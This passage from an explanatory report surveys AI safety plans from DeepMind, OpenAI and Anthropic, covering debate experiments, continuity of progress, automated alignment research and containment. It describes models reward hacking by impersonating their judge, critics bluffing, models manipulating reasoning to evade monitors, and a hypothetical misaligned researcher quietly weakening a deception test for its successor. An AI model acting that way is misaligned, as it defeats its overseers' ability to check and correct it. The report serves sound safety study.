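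The games are simple, researchers told the models to act deceptively, and Chatbot Arena is an imperfect measure of ability, so these percentages are not the chance of controlling a real AGI. The Exceptional level compares a system with skilled adults, not with its overseer, so it doesn't correspond to any particular Elo gap. A system at this level might be 400 points above one overseer and equal to another.

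### Debate experiments in 2026

When Shah and colleagues published their plan, the evidence for debate was mixed. Debate had helped judges in some experiments where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had not clearly beaten asking the judge to answer without one.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at DeepMind (2026) tested training a model through debate. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In ordinary training, the judge saw only the model's solution. In debate training, the same model also played a critic, which earned more reward when the judge rejected the solution. Neither the judge nor the training process had the correct answers, which the researchers used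 only to measure the results.

Under ordinary training, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's errors, a problem known as reward hacking. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments in which it impersonated the judge or a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training and 77.3% for training with an answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. Accuracy with debate also stayed high after the peak. This matters more in practice than the small gain at the peak, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

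These benefits depended on limiting the critic to 150 words or fewer. Without a limit, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques that swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. In a further experiment with a weakened judge, letting the solver answer the critic improved accuracy, but the critic often bluffed and the solver resorted to capital letters and accusations. The gap between judge and model was also modest, since the judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. Most people would be much further behind an Exceptional AGI across its whole range.

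Debate can also fail because the critic has nothing useful to add. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, comparing debate with a format in which a model defended its answer without a critic. Debate improved the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no clear difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on debate.

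People may get more from debate than weak AI judges do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments in which 507 participants chose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology. About half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Combining several people's judgments in a weighted vote produced a larger gain, from 45.8% to 65.3%. Listening to a single AI argue for one answer did not help.

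Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could have been due to chance. The human result supports debate as a way to correct mistaken beliefs, but 57.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. A developer would need much more reliable judgments before trusting them to prevent severe harm.

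Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asked whether the gap in ability between judge and model is the right thing to measure. He trained very small models on school mathematics with various AI judges, without debate. In both of the comparisons he had chosen in advance, the judge with the larger lead over the model was fooled sooner, 3.5 times sooner in one case, when it should have lasted longer if the gap were decisive. How badly a model could fool a judge was related to how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones. With only 12 combinations of model and judge, Wang could not formally separate the two explanations, and nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they graded. Even so, a developer would be unwise to rely on relative ability alone when choosing an overseer.

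### DeepMind's work by July 2026

Shah and Farquhar still describe the 2025 plan as the best statement of their team's overall vision, but some of the research has changed direction. In July 2026, most of the team's work on amplified oversight was going into debate experiments that it had not yet published. The study by Kenton and colleagues appeared in August 2026.

Work towards an understanding argument had gone less well. The team had concentrated on sparse autoencoders, tools meant to separate a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The results on practical tasks were mostly negative, so the team moved most of its effort elsewhere. It now uses whatever works on a specific problem, such as simple detectors that read a model's internal activity to help prevent misuse. This work is useful for safety, but it is far from understanding a model well enough to certify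 all its outputs.

Some progress on supervision has come from monitoring models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. Many researchers had doubted its value because it often fails to reflect how a model reached its answer. Shah and Farquhar argue that this happens mostly on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need to write anything down. On a task that requires long reasoning, the important steps have to appear in the text, so a monitor can look for signs of a harmful plan. Shah and Farquhar are also preparing for future models whose reasoning people cannot read.

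The team has also changed its approach to alignment. It previously favoured methods it thought could scale to superintelligence, and avoided working on Gemini's immediate priorities because they seemed poor analogies for future risks. It now works with the Gemini teams to align current models. Shah and Farquhar think the lessons should carry over to the systems that will substantially speed up AI research, because current models are probably similar enough to them. If such systems arrive soon, they may be the next few versions of Gemini.

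The new approach gives researchers real models to test, and a method that works can reach users quickly. It also relies more on gradual progress, because lessons from a current model are less useful if its successors differ greatly. The team is still working on the problem that the planning level was meant to illustrate, since its work on amplified oversight aims at superhuman systems.

### What a list of thresholds would miss

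A developer with thresholds only for cyberattacks and biological weapons could have overlooked much of this research. The contract-drafting AI might be harmless in both domains and still learn to hide flaws from its raters. It could then do the same in other work, and the developer might not find out until the system had become dangerous. Planning for a generally capable system helps the developer notice this problem early, because it leads them to ask who can judge the system's ordinary work.

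A longer list would catch some of it. DeepMind already tests models for stealth and for awareness of their situation, and its Frontier Safety Framework has a section on misalignment. But these tests measure what the model can do, and oversight also depends on the people and AI systems that check the model's work.

A general level is also too coarse to show whether oversight will work on a given task. In the 2026 experiments, the success of oversight depended on details such as whether the critic could spot errors that the judge missed, and whether the judge actually checked. A developer with an Exceptional AGI would have to measure these separately for contracts, medical advice and software, and the results could differ even though the system's level was the same for all three.

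## Leaving stronger systems for later

A safeguard that works on an Exceptional AGI may fail on its successors. In DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues leave many of these later problems unsolved because they expect to foresee them. Their assumption, which they call approximate continuity, is that general AI capabilities improve fairly smoothly and predictably as developers add computing power, data and research effort.

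If AI capabilities improve gradually, developers don't need safeguards for every system that someone might build. They can extrapolate current trends, prepare for the next few increases in scale, and test their safeguards on each new model. For example, if models are steadily getting better at hacking, a developer can improve its detection of misuse before the models become dangerous. Releasing models also helps, because users are likely to find abilities that the developer missed.

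### What counts as a jump

Approximate continuity allows a model to improve suddenly at a task, as long as it doesn't go from completely unable to reliably successful in one step. Shah and colleagues think the severe harms they worry about require complex plans, and a model that often fails at individual steps would struggle to carry one out.

For these plans to work, surprising gains in capability also have to be narrow, and rare enough that a developer has the resources to deal with each one. If a model suddenly became excellent at finding software flaws, its poor planning might still stop it from using them in a serious attack. A sudden improvement at everything would remove such obstacles together. Developers need a larger safety margin when progress is less predictable, and if progress were completely unpredictable, no practical margin would be large enough.

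The assumption covers what models can do, but not how they tend to behave. Shah made this distinction in his December 2025 interview with Wiblin, which 80,000 Hours published in 2026. He thought an unexpectedly capable model was unlikely, but said that a model's tendency to do bad things could change a lot from one version to the next, because it depends on details of the last stages of training. A developer therefore has to check each new model's behaviour even when its abilities are on trend.

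### Evidence for gradual progress

Shah and colleagues begin with the history of other technologies. When thousands of people try to improve something, they usually divide the work into many smaller problems. A breakthrough on one problem makes a limited difference overall, because progress then depends on the others. Katja Grace and colleagues searched for sudden leaps in technologies that people were trying hard to improve. They found several leaps that each equaled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, but they had searched widely, and Grace concluded that the chance of such a leap in AI was relatively low.

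AI performance has mostly improved smoothly when averaged over many tasks. Owen found that the effect of a tenfold increase in computing power on broad benchmark scores could be predicted to within 20 percentage points. That margin is wide for safety planning, since a model expected to score 60% might score 80%. Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks much more accurately, to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power that went into the model.

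Individual tasks are less predictable. Most of the reported jumps are at most 50 percentage points, and Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct. One was GPT-3's performance on a set of mathematical word problems. Training compute had risen more than tenfold in that case, so models of intermediate size might have shown a smoother rise.

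Some jumps may come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others. It will get the whole answer right about 0.1% of the time. If its accuracy on each digit rises to 90%, that figure becomes 35%, and at 99% it becomes 90%. A test that counts only complete answers will therefore show a leap even if the model's accuracy on single digits improved gradually.

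Shah and colleagues admit that this is limited comfort, because people often care about the complete answer. The same is true of harmful plans. For example, a cyberattack with ten necessary steps fails if any step fails, so gradual improvement at each step could produce a fairly sudden increase in successful attacks.

They also considered whether future AI might be different. The most convincing possibility they found was that some level of coherent reasoning would unlock many new abilities at once. They doubt this would have a large effect, since other technologies also have thresholds and rarely make sudden leaps.

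The evidence is weaker for abilities that people discover after a model's release. Someone outside the company might make a model much more capable by prompting it in a new way or connecting it to other software. Users would then have access to abilities that nobody had tested for safety. The company could not prevent this by extrapolating from the computing power it used for training.

### Faster research without a jump

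Approximate continuity puts no limit on how much AI can improve in a year. Suppose AI systems take over part of a company's research and double its total effort. If its models then improve twice as fast, progress still counts as continuous, because each unit of effort produces as much improvement as before. Shah and colleagues accept that AI with expert-level research skills could well cause a large jump measured in calendar time.

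They illustrate how this could happen with an equation from the economics of growth:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the efficiency of AI software, and the left-hand side is its rate of growth. I is research effort, and θ is a constant. The larger β is, the faster new ideas become harder to find, and the larger λ is, the more extra research effort helps.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, c. More efficient software lets the same computers do more research, so effort becomes c × A. Putting this into the equation gives:

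dA/dt = θ × c^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Runaway growth requires λ/β to be more than 1, in which case each improvement raises the rate of growth. If the ratio is less than 1, ideas become harder to find faster than the AI researchers can make up for it, and the rate of growth falls.

Erdil and colleagues estimated it at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15, which is too close to 1 to settle the matter. In other areas of software the typical estimate was above 1, but the data were too poor to be sure. The equation leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which makes runaway growth look easier than it would be. Holding the stock of computers fixed makes it look harder. Shah and colleagues conclude only that acceleration is plausible enough to plan for.

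Shah was more specific in the 80,000 Hours interview, speaking for himself and not for Google. He argued that better tools usually keep progress going at its existing rate. Chip designers once drew circuits by hand and now use software for most of this work, yet chips improved at a steady exponential rate throughout. He thought an AI that only wrote code would probably be another such tool, but one that came up with research ideas would be more like an additional researcher, and a company could run more copies of it as it became cheaper.

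Shah expected the first AI systems that could automate most AI research to be expensive, perhaps more expensive than people. AI research would then speed up over years instead of months, as the systems became cheaper. He guessed that building them might take about a decade. If he is right, developers have plenty of time to work on deferred risks, but DeepMind's plan also has to work if he is wrong, because it describes powerful AI by 2030 as plausible.

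### How much warning a developer would have

Gradual progress helps a developer only if it leaves enough time to build a safeguard. The Epoch Capabilities Index can help roughly estimate that time. It combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one score per model, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the index, estimated that the best models had been improving by about 15 points a year since April 2024.

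Suppose a deferred risk appears 10 points above the planning level, the safeguard against it would take 12 months to develop at today's pace of research, and the developer starts work when its models reach the planning level. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows where on the index an Exceptional AGI or a particular risk would fall.

| Pace of AI progress | Time until the risk appears | How much faster safety work must go | The same, if 3 of the 12 months cannot be shortened |
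|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 8 months | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 30 points a year | 4 months | 3 times | 9 times |

The last column allows for work that AI can't speed up, such as a three-month study with human volunteers. At the faster pace, the study would still take three months, leaving only one month for the rest of the work, which would normally take nine.

Shah and colleagues rely on safety research speeding up along with the rest of AI research, but the example suggests this isn't quite enough. If both double in speed, the safeguard takes six months but the developer has only four. Speeding up together keeps a project on time only if it would have been on time anyway. The developer also needs to estimate how long the safeguard will take, which is difficult when it has put off studying the risk.

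AI may speed up governance less than technical research. Shah noted that governance requires different skills, and he doubted that most governments would be willing to use AI to speed it up. If a deferred risk called for a new law or an agreement between companies, the part of the work that AI couldn't shorten might take much longer than three months.

### What happened to the trend

Google DeepMind researchers worked with Epoch AI on the method behind the index, and Shah said he would watch it for signs that progress was accelerating. So far it has shown no clear sign of this. Epoch AI found that the best score rose in a straight line, at 14 points a year, from the first reasoning models in September 2024 to the start of September 2026. It later gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, which makes the increase since GPT-5 about 16 points a year. The scores of leading models are uncertain by about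 three points either way, so this is close to the earlier rate.

But the trend changed in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves by how well each predicted later results. On three of four measures, the best description was one straight line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, a coding test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. The other three relied heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, so progress on other kinds of work may have been slower.

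It is hard to say whether the change in 2024 broke the assumption of approximate continuity. Developers had begun to use much more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and to let models do more computation before answering. The improvement may have been continuous if these count as extra inputs, but it looks more like a moderate jump if reasoning counts as a new method. Shah and colleagues allow for both, saying that a new training technique could cause a jump but probably won't.

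The index can't settle this question, because it shows progress over time and the assumption is about progress relative to inputs. Those inputs are also hard to measure. Epoch AI estimated that better software cuts the computing power needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about six each year, so counting only computing power would miss much of what drives progress. Outsiders couldn't test approximate continuity properly unless companies published how much research effort they were using, including the work done by AI.

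A steady index can also hide rapid change in a particular skill. The ARC-AGI tests measure how well people and AI systems learn something new. In the original version, the test-taker must work out the rule behind a visual pattern from a few examples. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, introduced a version made of small interactive games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The table compares three models on this test and on Epoch's index.

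| Model | Released in 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 155 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 162 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 167 | 62.7% |

Claude Opus 4.6 held the record of 0.5% when the test came out in March, and the record rose to 62.7% in less than six months. This is compatible with approximate continuity, because the improvement was on one kind of task and no single model took AI from complete failure to reliable success. But a developer who began a 12-month safety project when the test came out would have been less than halfway through it when Astra got its result.

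The software around a model also made a large difference. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to compare models. Without any retraining, it scored 99.9% with a setup that included OpenAI's own features for managing the information given to the model. Shah and colleagues worried that someone outside a company might discover this kind of change after a model's release.

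### Goal drift after 2025

DeepMind's plan defers work on goal drift, in which a system's goals change as it learns during use. Shah and colleagues expected AI to stay well behind people at learning new skills, and to help justify the deferral they cited the original ARC-AGI test, which they described as designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. By July 2026 the test was no longer hard for AI, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 97.5% according to the ARC Prize Foundation.

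The same model's 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 is a reason for caution, since it had nearly mastered one test of learning and still failed most of another. Companies can also train a model for a particular kind of test. Shah told 80,000 Hours that developers can usually raise their scores on a benchmark they choose to target, and that he would be more impressed if a model trained on one kind of practical task turned out to be good at quite different ones.

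In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to work out how a game behaves and how to win it. Nobody checks whether the model's values are the same afterwards, so even a perfect score would not show that its goals had changed. The games are also too small to make a model rethink ideas such as harm or honesty, which its safety training depends on. Goal drift would require much deeper learning that lasted long enough to affect what the system did next.

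Researchers could test this more directly by giving a model a long job in an unfamiliar setting and letting it build up notes and conclusions. They could compare its choices on safety questions before and after the job. If the choices changed, they could remove the notes to see whether the model went back to its earlier behaviour.

The ARC-AGI scores weaken one reason for thinking goal drift was far away. Another reason was that current designs can't do much step-by-step reasoning internally. But models can get around this limit by writing their reasoning down, so a model might revise its ideas over thousands of written steps. Developers would have a chance to notice this while they could still read the text. Shah's median estimate in the interview was that monitoring the text would remain useful for another four or five years.

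Shah and colleagues want developers to monitor this kind of learning, but they name no test score, deadline or kind of incident that would trigger a new assessment. Two readers could therefore look at Astra's result and disagree about whether the plan now requires one.

Shah avoids such rules because he thinks research changes too quickly for companies to bind themselves to particular actions. A few years before the interview, for example, many safety researchers wanted to train models on more papers about alignment so the models could help with the research. By the time of the interview, the prevailing view was that developers should remove those papers because they might teach a misaligned model how to avoid safeguards.

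This is a good argument against promising a specific safeguard years in advance, but a trigger could require much less. A company could promise to publish a new assessment of goal drift within three months if a model solved half of a new learning test within a year of the test's release. Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 would have met that condition. The company's researchers could still conclude that the risk was remote.

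### Planning three months to five years ahead

Some critics want developers to have a plan that extends to superintelligence before they build much stronger systems. Wiblin put this objection to Shah in the 80,000 Hours interview. Shah replied that his team usually plans between three months and five years ahead, depending on the problem. It tries to predict what will become important in that period and to be ready for it. He said it would be "sheer hubris" to claim to have found every problem that superintelligence might bring.

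Shah's example was anthropic reasoning, which concerns what people can infer from their own existence and from being the particular observers they are. On some theories, a human and an AI could have the same evidence, reason correctly and still reach different conclusions. People might therefore have to be careful about delegating research on such questions even to a perfectly aligned AI. He thought a problem like this could matter before superintelligence arrived, but he didn't think developers needed to solve it today.

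The example shows why nobody should expect a complete list of future problems, but it is a weaker reason for leaving known problems alone. Researchers have already described goal drift and some conditions that might produce it, so they could study it without having to imagine everything a superintelligence might do.

Shah became worried about misalignment because of systems whose arguments people can't follow, and he thought existing models were not yet like that. Their good behaviour was therefore not much evidence that alignment methods would work later. If progress is gradual, developers can test their methods many times before they face systems like that, but tests on easier cases may not reveal how the methods fail on harder ones.

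Mowshowitz had asked in 2025 for a backup plan in case progress did jump. Shah gave a partial answer. If his team saw a problem coming and was unprepared, the options would include slowing down, pausing development and talking to governments. But he described his team's role as advisory. He would take a concern to Anca Dragan, his manager and a co-lead of Gemini training, who could recommend against a launch. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, could overrule them both. A backup plan would still need to specify in advance what evidence should lead to a pause, especially if there were only a few weeks to decide.

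A five-year horizon is also uncertain because progress may speed up. At 15 points a year on Epoch's index, models would gain 75 points in five years. If the pace doubled, they would gain those 75 points in two and a half years, and a safeguard scheduled for the fourth year would arrive too late. Shah and colleagues measure continuity by inputs because they expect that calendar time may become a poor guide to progress. For the same reason, developers would do better to tie deadlines for deferred work to what models can do.

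## Plans aimed at an AI that can do alignment research

Developers who put off a safety problem often expect AI to help solve it later. Some plans make that help their main goal and aim for an AI system that can do alignment research. People would align this first system themselves and check it as well as they could. It would then work out how to align a stronger successor, which would do the same for the system after it.

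These plans define their target by a job, alignment research, rather than by a percentile of human performance. An automated alignment researcher could be very bad at diagnosing illnesses or drafting contracts, as long as it could come up with research ideas, test them and judge the results. Aligning such a system should be easier than aligning a superintelligence, because people can still follow much of what a system near their own level does. But every later system would depend on the first one, so an early mistake could spread to all of them.

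### OpenAI's Superalignment plan

The best-known plan of this kind is OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the company's new Superalignment team, aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. They thought superintelligence could arrive that decade, and they expected the usual method of training on human ratings to fail once AI was much smarter than the raters.

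Sutskever and Leike planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of computing power. Many copies of even an ordinary researcher could be very useful. The plan therefore involved two capability levels, human level for the researcher and superintelligence for the AI it would work out how to align. They wrote that they aimed at superintelligence and not just AGI because they were unsure how fast AI would develop and preferred the harder target.

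They described three steps for aligning the first automated researcher:

1. Develop a training method for tasks that people find hard to judge. Other AI systems would help evaluate the researcher's work, as in amplified oversight. The team would also study whether a model that people had supervised on easy tasks behaved well on tasks they couldn't supervise.
2. Check the resulting model. Automated tools would search for situations in which it behaved badly, and for signs of trouble in its internal activity.
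3. Test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks caught them.

The third step tests the checks from the second step on a model deliberately trained to be misaligned, much as a hospital might test its own laboratory with a blood sample from a known disease. For example, the team could train a model to hide flaws in computer code whenever a certain customer's name appeared. If the checks missed this, the team would know not to trust a clean result from them. The weakness is that researchers can plant only the kinds of misalignment they have thought of.

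Sutskever and Leike also said that solving the problem would include convincing the machine learning and safety community that they had solved it. This gave outsiders a role, but the plan did not specify what evidence should convince them. Filan, introducing AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), described the target as a "trustworthy" human-level researcher. Most of the difficulty is in establishing that the system is trustworthy, since it could be good at research long before anyone had reason to trust it.

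### How the team ended

OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be spent over four years, but the team lasted less than a year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and that OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. Quartz reported that other research groups in the company would take over the work.

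About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn anonymously that it never received anything close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. The team did publish a study in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Leike wrote after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

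OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, replied that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They called for rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop, which Kahn took to mean more work on models under development and less on theoretical ways to make future models safe.

The promise was vague. One source said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the final year. It also applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total later quadrupled, 20% of the original amount would be only 5% of the new total, and OpenAI could have kept its promise without spending more than that on alignment.

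Automated researchers would not remove this problem. They need computers to run on, and other teams in the company will want the same computers to build more capable models or serve customers.

### The research intern

According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, Altman announced two new targets in October 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI would build an AI research assistant that worked at the level of an intern, and by March 2028 it would build a more advanced AI researcher. These targets concern AI research in general, whereas the 2023 plan was specifically for alignment research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that an automated AI researcher can also work on safety and alignment. It can, but the same system can also work on making AI more capable, and the targets don't specify how OpenAI will divide the system's time between the two.

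OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first target. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The table gives its main figures on how its researchers use AI agents.

| Measure | OpenAI's figure | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
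| Total running time of agents, mid-August | 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday | An agent can run for hours without producing anything useful |
| Spending on agents by the median researcher | More than $600 a day at public prices | This is a cost, not a result |
| Spending at the 90th percentile of researchers | More than $7,000 a day at public prices | The same |
| Experiments per active experimenter | The highest since tracking began in January 2025 | The company also had much more computing power |
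| Successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | More than half involved at least one human intervention | Failed tasks are not included |

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the first figure as three days of research output for each day of human work. But OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, so eight hours spent on a bad idea count as a full workday. eWeek also cautions that the figure does not show how many researchers the agents could replace.

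The figure on interventions is more informative. OpenAI counted interventions only among successful tasks, so the share of all tasks that agents complete on their own also depends on how often they succeed. For example, if agents attempt 100 tasks and succeed at 60 (both numbers are invented), and people have to step in on 33 of those 60, the agents have completed only 27 of the 100 on their own. OpenAI adds that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so they probably need more help with work that would take a person several days.

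Agents also do very little of the high-level planning. People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. This is a serious limitation for alignment research, because deciding whether to believe an encouraging result may be the hardest part. An agent that can't make that decision can still save an alignment researcher a lot of time by fixing bugs quickly.

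OpenAI says it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). In an essay published the same day, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that the best argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need to build defences, but that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Kahn called this circular because it proposes building more powerful AI to address the danger that powerful AI creates.

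Such a plan would not be circular if AI became good at alignment research before it could defeat the checks on its work, because developers could use it in the period between. Plans of this kind depend mainly on that period, and nobody knows how long it would last. Pachocki's essay gives a reason to worry that it may be short. He wrote that monitoring a model's written reasoning was becoming less reliable, because advanced models can manipulate that reasoning and can sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any. Shah's estimate of another four or five useful years may therefore be too hopeful.

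Developers would also have to spend that period on alignment. OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests that this won't happen automatically. After OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2% in a week, and about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. A company that slows work on its most capable model may do more research on its other models instead.

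### Bowman's three stages

Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024) places automated alignment research in a longer sequence of work. Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, wrote the essay as a personal view of what Anthropic or a similar company would have to do. He divides the work into stages relative to transformative AI, which he defines roughly as AI that could replace people in every job they can do remotely, including AI research.

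The first stage is preparation. Before transformative AI arrives, a developer should largely solve alignment for early versions of it. Bowman doesn't think the solution has to be perfect at this point, because people won't yet trust AI with the highest-stakes decisions and will probably catch misbehaviour before it causes a global catastrophe. He also wants safeguards that would prevent serious harm even if the system were trying to cause it.

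Bowman calls the second stage "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework". In this stage, AI can do the work of human researchers, mostly in ways that people can follow. Developers use it to find out how to align systems far more capable than people. People still have to understand the research well enough to judge its progress. Bowman warns that this stage could end abruptly if AI began to improve itself very quickly.

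Bowman lists no tasks for the third stage, in which AI is broadly superhuman. He thinks developers who have not solved the main safety problems by then are unlikely to recover from a major mistake. He hopes institutions with democratic legitimacy will be making the most important decisions.

This ties the developer's deadline to what AI can do, which is more useful than OpenAI's four-year deadline if progress speeds up. But the standard rises sharply between the first two stages. An imperfect solution is enough for early transformative AI, while by the end of the second stage developers must have "fully, perfectly solved" alignment or a related problem such as corrigibility (making a system accept correction). Bowman relies on automated researchers to get from the imperfect solution to the full one.

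He acknowledges that his stages assume risk rises with capability in a fairly predictable way, and he takes the individual goals more seriously than the division into stages. A system could be excellent at AI research before it could replace an accountant or a lawyer. Such a system would not yet be transformative AI by his definition, but a developer could use it for much of the second stage's work, and it could speed up the development of its successors.

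The first commenter on Bowman's essay on LessWrong doubted that a perfect solution was likely, because Bowman had listed no concrete research that might produce one. The commenter preferred to stop for a while at AI about as capable as the best human experts. Developers would make these systems trustworthy enough to rely on even when people couldn't check their answers. They would then try to delay much more capable AI, ideally for several years, and use the systems' work to make international agreements easier to reach and verify. This plan still hands research over to AI, but it doesn't require the first automated researchers to align a superintelligence quickly.

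### Alignment and containment

Shah and colleagues say that the approach in DeepMind's 2025 plan could be specialised for building an automated safety researcher, though automated research is not the plan's main aim. The plan is closer to OpenAI's than this suggests, because they believe that AI will eventually have to do "the vast majority of the cognitive labor relevant to AI safety" if safety is to keep up with capabilities.

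DeepMind expects the transition to automated research to be a time of higher risk, because research will move quickly and people will have little time to make decisions. People will therefore need efficient ways to verify the results of AI safety research. The methods DeepMind is developing for any highly capable system, such as amplified oversight, would also apply to an automated researcher, so they remain useful if automated research arrives late or disappoints.

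Like Bowman, Shah and colleagues want to contain a model that turns out to be misaligned by restricting and monitoring what it does. Good containment could be enough for many jobs. For example, a misaligned system that translates manuals can do limited damage if it has no internet access and someone checks its translations.

Containment is much less reassuring when the system's job is to align its successor. Suppose the system is misaligned and designs a test for deception that leaves out one kind of situation in which its successor will deceive people. The system doesn't have to escape or break any rule, because the developers asked for the test and take it out of the secure environment themselves. They then use it to approve a more capable model, which may be harder to contain.

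Anthropic made a similar point on its alignment blog in 2025. If misaligned models were motivated to sabotage research or underperform on purpose, developers who trusted them might not notice the sabotage or be able to undo it. But if developers distrusted the models, they would lose the benefit of their best tools.

A contained model can still contribute if people can check its work without trusting it. For example, they can verify a formal mathematical proof with a simple program, whatever the motives of the system that wrote it. Where no such check exists, developers need good reason to believe that the model is aligned. They also need it to be competent, because a well-meaning model could accidentally leave the same gap in a test that a misaligned one might leave on purpose.

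Mistakes can build up over several generations. If each system had a 95% chance of aligning the next one, and the chances were independent, the probability of ten successes in a row would be about 60%. People could improve those odds by catching a failure and repeating the step. But if every generation used the same flawed test, all ten steps could appear to succeed even if some had failed.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

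In August 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how well current AI can do one part of this job. They used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and receive a score. It could see the other agents' results and build on them.

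The score was based on how much of the gap between the model's original performance and a perfect result the new method closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 60% to 90% on a test closes 75% of the gap to a perfect score. Each kind of behaviour had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results, which penalises uneven progress. For example, closing 90% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third gives a geometric mean of 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%. The researchers rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

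| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it privately knows is false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
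| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an unnecessary advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
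| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and in almost every case they reduced the bad behaviour in longer simulated conversations.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and all had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved safety and passed the check on general abilities. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

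Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct contest, because the people never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them. The agents could try again after every result. The agents' best score was also the highest of about 150, and if 150 equally good methods are scored on a noisy test, the top score will overstate how good that method is. The study provides stronger evidence that agents can search through methods cheaply (about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher) than that they have better ideas.

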